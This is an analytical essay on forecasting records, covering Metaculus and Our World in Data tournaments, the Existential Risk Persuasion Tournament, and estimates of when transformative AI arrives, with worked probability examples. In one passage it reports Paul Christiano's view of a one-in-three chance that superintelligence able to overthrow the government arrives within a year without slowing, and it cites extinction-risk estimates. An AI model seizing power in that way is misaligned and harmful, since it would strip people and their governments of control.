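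In October 2022, Metaculus and Our World in Data, a site that publishes global statistics, opened a tournament that asked for numerical forecasts of 30 measures, ranging from homicides to the number of chickens slaughtered. Forecasters gave a range of values for each measure in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. According to the rules in Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the tournament offered $8,000 for accuracy on the 2023 questions and another $8,000 for 2025. For the three later years, the only prizes were for written comments, which three administrators would rate for their reasoning and usefulness.

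About 20 professional forecasters, drawn from the most accurate 2% of Metaculus users, separately answered 20 of the questions. The public tournament was open to more than 2,000 people, but Metaculus reports that on average only 19 of them answered each question.

The next table compares both groups' median forecasts for 2025, as they stood in early 2023, with the latest available figures. Metaculus may resolve some questions differently, because it has until May 2027 to score them for prizes.

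| Measure in 2025 | Professionals | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.18 billion | 8.21 billion | about 8.2 billion |
| Carbon dioxide emissions (tonnes) | 38.1 billion | 36.2 billion | about 38.1 billion |
| Objects launched into space | 4,300 | 4,000 | 4,510 |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles | 9,520 | 9,380 | about 9,610 |
| Share of people living where same-sex marriage is legal | 18% | 16% | about 18% |
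| People living in liberal democracies | 1.00 billion | 1.10 billion | about 0.6 billion |
| Speed of the fastest ranked supercomputer (exaflops) | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Computation in the largest AI training run (operations) | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The first five forecasts were good, especially the professionals'. But population and warhead numbers barely change in three years, and many forecasters started from the UN's population projection of 8.19 billion. Doing well on such questions shows that a forecaster can find a good source and keep to its figure.

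The professionals' forecast of the top supercomputer speed in 2025 was less accurate than assuming no change since 2022. The fastest machine in 2022 ran at 1.1 exaflops, so a no-change forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.6, while the professionals were too high by a factor of 2.3. They had roughly followed the trend, which one of them calculated as growth by a factor of 1.53 a year since 2011. That rate gives 3.9 exaflops for 2025.

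Both groups' AI forecasts were far too low. The professionals expected the computation used in the largest training runs to double about every ten months. Their median forecast for 2025 was about a seventeenth of the actual figure, and the public's was about an eighth. Epoch AI put the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2025 at "a few", so the largest run wasn't an exception. Training computation is the only measure in the table on which the public was clearly closer than the professionals.

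The miss on democracy is harder to judge. Most of the fall came from a single decision by V-Dem, a research project that classifies political systems, to stop counting the United States as a liberal democracy. The professionals had mentioned that the country might lose its status because of turmoil around the 2024 elections. A forecaster could have given that a 30% chance and still had a median of about a billion, because a median doesn't reflect an event with less than a 50% chance. The lower end of the forecasters' ranges is a better guide to whether they took the danger seriously enough. At a later date the public's lower quartile for 2025 was still 978 million, so the public gave less than a 25% chance to anything as low as the actual figure.

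### When the statistics change

Some of these results also depend on when somebody looks up the answer. Metaculus' *What will be the annual number of objects launched into space* records a result of 2,660 for 2023. By that figure, the public's early forecast of 2,700 was about 1.5% too high and the professionals' 3,000 was 13% too high. But Our World in Data's *Annual number of objects launched into space* (2026) now gives 2,903 for the same year, which makes the professionals' forecast the closer one. Under the question's rules, Metaculus uses the first credible figure and ignores later revisions. This is sensible because a contest has to end, but it means the winner was the group that better predicted a provisional count.

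For the democracy question, *How many people will be living in liberal democracies in the world*, Metaculus first showed a 2023 result of 1.42 billion, well above the public's closing forecast of 1.03 billion. The page now shows 1.05 billion, which is close to the forecast. The no-change rule was still more accurate, because the question's text gave the 2021 figure as 1.05 billion, the same as the result now shown.

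Other questions may have no answer. The Global Terrorism Database, the source for the question on deaths from terrorism, has no data for 2023 or 2025. Another source lists about 13,800 deaths for 2019, compared with about 20,000 in the database, so switching sources could make a reasonable forecast look bad. The official US series on the cost of sequencing a human genome also stopped at 2022. Two of the 20 questions given to the professionals lost their data within about three years, and questions about 2052 will need data for another 27 years.

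### What the forecasters expected later

The next table gives the public's forecasts for two measures after the 2023 results were in. Each range runs from the lower to the upper quartile, so the forecasters gave the answer an even chance of falling inside it.

| Year | Objects launched into space: median (range) | People in liberal democracies: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 11,500 (5,690 to 24,100) | 1.17 billion (0.87 to 1.57 billion) |
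| 2052 | 41,200 (12,600 to 176,000) | 1.27 billion (0.60 to 2.33 billion) |
| 2122 | 487,000 (27,100 to 11.8 million) | 1.38 billion (0.12 to 4.01 billion) |

The ranges for 2122 are so wide that the forecasters were close to admitting ignorance. That seems right, and sceptics would welcome it. The democracy forecast for 2032 already looks somewhat doubtful, because the count for 2025 is below the bottom of its range. The count could recover quickly if V-Dem classed the United States as a democracy again or if India qualified, which the professionals thought possible by 2032.

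Most of these numbers are conditional forecasts. If humanity dies out or no longer has a developed society, Metaculus will cancel every question except those on population and economic growth. The forecast of 1.38 billion people in liberal democracies therefore leaves out the worst futures. The population question includes them, and the professionals gave a 16% chance that fewer than 500 million humans would be alive in 2122. Some of that 16% may come from futures in which nobody was killed, because the project's definition of "human" excludes people so altered by technology that they could no longer have children with people of 2022.

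The professionals made bolder claims in their written reasons. They thought that by 2122 AGI would have existed for decades, and tens or hundreds of millions of people would spend much of the year away from Earth. Some gave Taiwan about a 60% chance of having nuclear weapons by 2032 if China kept threatening it but did not invade before the 2030s. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study had given Taiwan a 1% chance over 25 years.

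Some forecasters considered growth in output per person of up to 40% a year through 2122, which the report equates with 78,000 times the present level. These figures are inconsistent, because a century of 40% growth would multiply output per person by about 400 trillion. Growth of about 12% a year would be enough to multiply it by 78,000. Few people can judge by intuition what a growth rate does over a century, so long-range forecasters should work out the final level as well as the rate.

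### Social scientists against simple rules

Most of the Metaculus measures were economic, technical or demographic. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested forecasts of attitudes and feelings. In the study, 86 teams of researchers received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarization and racial bias. The teams then forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. For comparison, 802 members of the public did the same task with the same data.

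On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did better on four measures (life satisfaction, polarization and two measures of bias about gender and careers), but the evidence of a difference was strong only for life satisfaction. The study also compared their forecasts with three simple statistical rules, which used the historical average, random steps from the latest value, or a straight line through past data. The scientists beat all three on just one of the 12 measures.

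Six months later, 120 teams made new forecasts with the newer data. This time they beat all three rules on five measures, mostly of racial and gender bias. On polarization, their errors were about twice as large as the straight line's. Only one of the top teams from the first round was among the winners of the second, which suggests that luck decided many of the rankings.

The more accurate teams tended to have published research on the subject they were forecasting, to combine several disciplines, to use simple models and to base their forecasts on past data. Specialists also had an advantage in the nuclear study. But the teams chose their own methods, and a careful team may be more likely both to use a simple model and to check its work, so the simple model may not be the only reason for its accuracy.

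The first year of a pandemic was an unusual time to test forecasters. The organizers had picked the topics partly because theory linked them to disease and isolation, so the scientists had some reason to expect changes. Many of them may have expected too much change, and predicting no change was a hard strategy to beat.

A year is also too short to test much of what social scientists know. Their theories often concern slow causes, such as one generation replacing another, which barely change monthly figures within a year. The contest would have missed Treisman's link between income and democracy, for example, because it is reliable only over a decade or more. The scientists might therefore do better against simple rules at 20 years than at one, but they might also do worse, since the errors from a wrong theory would have more time to grow.

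A newer contest may help to settle this. In the University of Waterloo's *The tournament*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public made predictions about health, war, the economy and the climate one, two and 20 years ahead. They did so first in 2022 and again in 2023 and 2024, so the first 20-year predictions can be checked in 2042.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest contest to connect short-range accuracy with beliefs about the distant future took place between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other global dangers. They answered up to 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about 2100, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

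By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about the same as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

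Individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, and both rules do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians still did not beat the trend rule, and there is only weak evidence that they were slightly better than the no-change rule.

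Someone who assumed that AI would stay as it was in 2022 would have scored well on average across the 38 questions while being completely wrong about AI. The participants expected progress, but much less than there was. The next table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

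| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, and gave the olympiad result nearly four times the probability. But the four tests are far from independent, because all of them depended on how quickly language models improved overall.

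On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000.

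In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People who devote their careers to a technology may tend to believe in it, which helps their forecasts for some technologies and hurts them for others. If the organisers had asked more questions about AI and fewer about hydrogen, the experts would probably have looked like the better forecasters overall.

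The participants' spending forecasts were also cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the superforecasters' median for spending on the largest AI training run in 2024 as $35 million. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year to 2050, compared with Epoch's 34% to 91%. When the Institute put the tournament's forecasts of spending and technical progress into Epoch's model, the median date for transformative AI was 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers and 2052 with the experts', compared with 2036 under Epoch's own assumptions.

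A clearer test of the two groups will come in 2030. One question asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probability was 1% by 2030, about 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five of them answered.

### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100

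Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about catastrophe than about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median expert's chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6%, and the median superforecaster's as 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

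Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the risks. Accuracy therefore did not help to show whom to believe, as the organisers had hoped it would.

Superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts in this tournament, and individuals' overall accuracy was not associated with either lower or higher estimates of risk. This weakens the popular argument that we should accept the superforecasters' lower estimates because they have better records. It also weakens the popular argument that the surprising progress of AI vindicates the people who fear it most, since a person can be right about how fast AI will learn mathematics but wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

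It doesn't follow that short-range skill is irrelevant to long-range questions. The 38 results are a noisy measure of skill, and noise hides correlations. If a person's true beliefs about risk are known exactly, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from real differences in skill. Suppose luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation, so that reliability is 0.25. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations almost that large, so the tournament could easily have missed a real link. The participants were also all fairly skilled, and it is difficult to measure the effects of skill among people who differ so little in it.

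Even a strong correlation would have shown only that good short-range forecasters tend to hold a certain opinion about 2100, perhaps because of their profession or their friends, and not whether that opinion was right. A planner would want to know whether short-range accuracy correlates with accuracy about 2100, which nobody can measure yet. Answers due in 2030 and 2050 will at least show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight and 28 years.

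The organisers tried another early indicator, the ability to predict other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Karger and colleagues proposed rewarding this ability, but it would have been a poor guide to the truth about AI progress, because both groups were wrong.

The forecasts may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey, members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. Some readers suspected that percentages draw people towards figures between 1 and 99, while others blamed the examples shown with the question. An employee of the Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change their estimates by a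 factor of 1,000, more than enough to account for the gap between 6% and 1%.

### Why debate changed few minds

The organisers paid participants to persuade one another. The participants argued at great length over four months, but few changed their minds, even among the most active.

Some of the reasons were practical. Some participants later recalled teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, hastily written notes, and replies that could take more than a week to arrive. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Another, who had never had a really productive disagreement in a comment thread, wanted to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind people's numbers. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the remaining superforecasters had few experts to argue with.

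The groups also differed in background. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people treat human extinction as a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to spend months on such a tournament. They would also have already weighed most of the arguments, so hearing them again would have given them no reason to change their forecasts.

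The participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range indicators, so events over the next few years were unlikely to settle their disagreement. Those who gave a high chance of disaster from AI also tended to give high chances of disaster from pandemics and nuclear weapons. This suggests that many of them were applying a general view of how fragile the world is. Neither an argument about how AI works nor a correct forecast about next year's models would change that view.

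## Estimating when transformative AI will arrive

Planners need a working timeline now because they can't wait until 2050 to learn which of the tournament's participants were right about AI. Published estimates run from 2027 to after 2050. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree and partly because their estimates describe different events, depend on different conditions and date from different months of a year in which AI advanced quickly.

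### Choosing the milestone

Forecasters usually try to predict when AI will reach a particular capability, because it would be hard to name the year in which AI had changed society as much as the industrial revolution did. They commonly use three capability milestones.

The nearest milestone is an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, define it as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than the AI. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

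The third milestone covers far more of the economy. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters who have answered regular surveys since mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as an AI on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The AI may cost at most five times as much as human labour.

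A company could reach the second milestone years before the third. A system that excels at AI research may still be poor at tax law, and the company may not sell it. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many of the researchers interviewed expected the leading companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. An agency that worries about the theft of dangerous models should therefore track the second milestone, the superhuman researcher, while a ministry deciding how many accountants to train should track the third. None of the three milestones includes robots, so a builder needs a different one that does.

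Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift forecasts of transformative AI by decades. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for AI that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person. When the question asked about the "full automation of labor", the median was more than 69 years later. Some gap is reasonable, because "most professions" leaves out the hardest ones. But it is hard to believe that the remaining jobs would take seven more decades to automate, so many respondents were probably reacting to the phrase.

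### Current estimates

Two of the estimates below come from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel explains why he changed his mind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Estimate |
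|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, if nobody substantially slows AI down |
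| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | 10–20% before 2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | As good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
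| Patel | November 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

The panel's dates make the milestone look closer than the experts expect, because they assume that it arrives this century. The experts put the chance of that at 80% and, if it does, the chance of arrival by 2050 at 50%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same method gives 20% by 2039, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough, because they multiply the medians of two separate answers.

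The panel question also asks when more than half of the panellists will agree that such an AI exists. A panellist who expects the AI in 2035, but doesn't expect most of the panel to agree until 2040, should answer 2040. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question for similarly mixing beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. The organisers corrected their description of that question but maintained that their main findings stood. They wanted a question they could score, and a vote may be the only practical way to score a milestone this complicated.

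The panel answered before AI's run of mathematical proofs in the autumn of 2026, and the other forecasters answered after it. A new survey of the panel might give earlier dates even if its members reasoned the same way as before.

### How the short estimates work

The AI Futures Project based its August forecast partly on a calculation of "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

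The weakest input is the present uplift. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in an April survey, but METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by only a year, to about May 2029, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low start. The forecast therefore depends far more on whether the growth continues.

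When the three forecasters combined several methods, their median dates for an automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. They disagreed much more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, but Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. A forecaster with a median of 2030 can therefore still see a real chance that the milestone is decades away.

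In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a figure that high by then had been less than 4%. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, where the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

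The agreement among several methods is less reassuring than it looks because they all use recent data, much of it from Anthropic. A temporary burst of progress there would skew all their estimates. If a model gave a measurement a very low probability, that is also a reason to doubt the measurement. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

Patel relies on the same METR report and on an argument about the nature of AI research. In mathematics, AI has solved hundreds of important problems by trying ideas persistently and connecting distant fields, but it has not yet shown that it can ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this ability matters less in AI research, where a company only needs to find out whether a new method trains a better model, and can usually measure this. He expects automated research to compress many years of progress into one.

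Erdil doubts that last step. It requires AI to keep finding improvements with a roughly fixed stock of chips and non-synthetic data. Each improvement also has to make the next one easy enough to find that the process continues through many tenfold gains. Erdil doesn't rule this out but thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in it. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that even Erdil's figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

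Forecasters have also changed their minds often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that forecasters mostly moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. A year of revisions in one direction may mean they are reacting too slowly, though anyone who concluded this in 2025 would have moved their dates even later, and the early 2026 revisions went the other way.

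### What the forecasters' records show

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take between six and 18 months.

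Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes Todd. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table were higher than most.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
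| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Medians: 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no | No |

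Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores could rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a tiny score may be only a few doublings away from a high one.

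The largest error was in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents answers that AI Impacts collected from AI researchers in December 2024. Todd reports that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Later forecasts were hardly better. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts gave a 60% chance of such a solution by 2040, and Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that even in summer 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance for that year.

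A single 5% event is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The errors on capabilities are stronger evidence because nearly all went the same way, although, as in the 2022 tournament, they weren't independent. Forecasts for 2025 alone were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, and that only one benchmark forecast, on cybersecurity, was badly wrong. People may forecast AI fairly well over one year and poorly over two or more, because a small error in the growth rate compounds.

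It seems right to move the panel's capability dates somewhat earlier, but there is no formula for how much. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof, so forecasters who greatly underestimated AI's progress on proofs may not be as wrong about when it could run a hospital. There is a stronger case for not preferring superforecasters' estimates to the experts' on this subject, whatever their record in geopolitics, because superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

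### How far to move forecasts of social effects

People who underestimated AI capabilities did not also underestimate AI's effects on GDP and jobs. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and slightly overestimated economic indicators. Correcting every AI forecast in the same direction would therefore be a mistake.

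The correct GDP forecasts are still weak evidence about the next twenty years, because people with short timelines made them too. Todd thought AGI by 2030 was a significant possibility but expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. Suppose a planner gives equal chances to two theories, that AI's effects come soon after the capability and that they take decades. If a normal economy in 2026 had a 90% chance under the first theory and a 99% chance under the second, seeing a normal economy lowers the probability of the first only from 50% to 48%.

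A planner can estimate the date of a social effect by adding a delay to the date the capability arrives. If the planner expects accounting firms to take ten years to reorganise once a system can do an accountant's work, and that system arrives in 2030 rather than 2040, the effect on jobs moves from 2050 to 2040. The system's earlier arrival is not a direct reason to shorten the ten-year delay.

The panel's views on AI's social impact have moved much less than the benchmarks. It rates AI's likely impact in 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, 8 is electricity, 9 is agriculture and 10 is the rise of humans. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or 10, probably the closest match to transformative AI, and a roughly 20% chance of the panel's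 AGI milestone by 2039. Many experts seem to think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because one is an average and the other comes from medians.

### Will institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how soon its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

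The history of electrification gives them some support. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920, because owners had to redesign the buildings before the motors were worth having. At the end of 2025, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help, which also suggests that AI was improving much faster than people were adopting it.

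*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) concedes much of this, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that a model able to solve a Millennium problem can't do a video editor's job. Patel's case for faster effects is that advances in AI research spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for writing and images. If automated research produced as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, the resulting systems might learn a job as flexibly as a person does. An employer could then use such a system without redesigning the office around it, and the comparison with electric motors would fail.

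One of Patel's critics replied that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat, and that this requires expensive data. Patel agrees that better data explains more of the progress in basic training than better model designs do, but answers that the improvements came mostly from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without outside specialists. This is a good answer for general language ability, but it is less convincing for jobs whose skills nobody has written down.

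There is very little evidence on how society would change after AI research was automated. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey on the question, but the survey included only eight experts and ten superforecasters, and METR reports significant disagreement about what the measurements imply.

The two sides may both be right about different parts of society. However well designed, a new cancer drug still needs trials and a new railway still needs land. Fraud, hacking and propaganda don't need permission, so their delay may be close to zero. A planner should therefore estimate a separate delay for each effect. Suppose, for example, that the chance of the capability is 30% by 2030 and 55% by 2042, and the delay is either three years (40% likely) or 15 years (60% likely). The chance of the effect by 2045 is then 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 30%, or 40%. This assumes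 that the delay doesn't depend on when the capability arrives, which may be false if it arrives early because of a sudden jump to much more capable systems.

### Allowing for deliberate slowing

Companies or governments might also choose to hold AI back. The AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts accounted for this, and some of its forecasters had assumed that they did not. Since August, the group's dates have assumed that AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

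Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, attaches a similar condition to his estimate. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if AI development isn't slowed. Christiano wants a pause in work on better algorithms at the frontier until security and safety catch up. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A planner who used their dates without the condition would be assuming that the pauses they recommend won't happen.

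To convert a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an overall forecast, the planner needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance of reaching the milestone despite one. Suppose the chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% without a serious slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a serious slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 48%. The panel was asked what will actually happen, so its forecasts already include the chance of a slowdown, and correcting them would count it twice.

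Slowdowns are probably more likely in futures where AI advances alarmingly fast. Accounting for them should therefore lower the probability of arrival in the next few years more than in the 2040s, rather than push every date back by a year. If a company trains a model but keeps it off the market, the capability still arrives on time, but society changes later. If only one company stops, a rival may reach the milestone instead.

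Forecasts that assume no substantial slowdown in AI development are hard to score. A strict government pause in 2027 would void that year's forecast, but graders could argue about whether three months of extra safety tests count as going slower than was feasible. The forecaster should define a substantial slowdown in advance, for example as a legal limit on training or a public agreement among the leading companies that lasts at least six months.

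### Pooling the estimates

Averaging the median dates of these estimates gives a nearly meaningless answer, because a superhuman researcher in 2027 and full automation in 2040 are different events. Even for a single milestone, an average date doesn't show how likely the early and late dates are.

It is better to choose one milestone and a few years, then average the probabilities that the milestone arrives by each year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how this works for AI Impacts' surveys. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst fits a continuous curve to each respondent's answers, then combines the curves. Both steps involve judgement. Three points leave a lot of freedom in the shape of a curve, especially after the last point.

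Forecasts of other milestones can still set limits. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat 90th-percentile professionals. So the chance of reaching the expert level by a given date can't exceed the chance of reaching the professional level by then, provided the AI's developer sells it at an acceptable price. But an automated coder could arrive long before either, so its date only suggests how early the others might come.

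The next table pools estimates for the panel's milestone. The panel's 22% for 2040 follows from its published figures. Erdil's 50% is for full automation, a different milestone, so it is probably too low here. His 20% for 2030 is the top of his range for an intelligence explosion before 2029. The other figures are guesses, and those in the third row include an allowance for slowing.

| Estimate | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
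|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | 5% | 22% |
| Erdil | 20% | 50% |
| AI Futures Project and Patel, counted once | 60% | 85% |
| Average with equal weights | 28% | 52% |
| Average with 60% of the weight on the panel | 19% | 40% |

The AI Futures Project and Patel share a row because both rely heavily on METR's report about Anthropic, and counting them separately would count that report twice. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, also helped Patel research the essay. The panel has many more members, but they read the same news and made similar errors about mathematics, so its size doesn't justify giving it nearly all the weight.

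With equal weights, the milestone has more than a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2030 and almost a one-in-two chance of not arriving by 2040. The average of the three medians, taking 2028 for the third row, would be 2039, and a planner who saw only that date might prepare for neither possibility. Changing the weights moves the 2030 probability between 19% and 28%, while the highest and lowest estimates are 55 points apart. A planner who can't decide whom to trust can therefore still use the narrower range to test whether a plan would change anywhere within it.

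## Combining ordinary trends with the chance of early transformative AI

A planner who has settled on an AI timeline must still answer ordinary questions about 2050, such as how many people will have jobs. One method is to forecast as if transformative AI were not coming, forecast again for early and late arrival, and average the answers, weighting them by how likely each arrival date is. This method uses what people already know about slow change and shows where early AI would make that knowledge useless.

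### Risks and ranges without transformative AI

If an event has a chance p of happening in any one year, independently of other years, the chance that it never happens in T years is (1 − p)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^T

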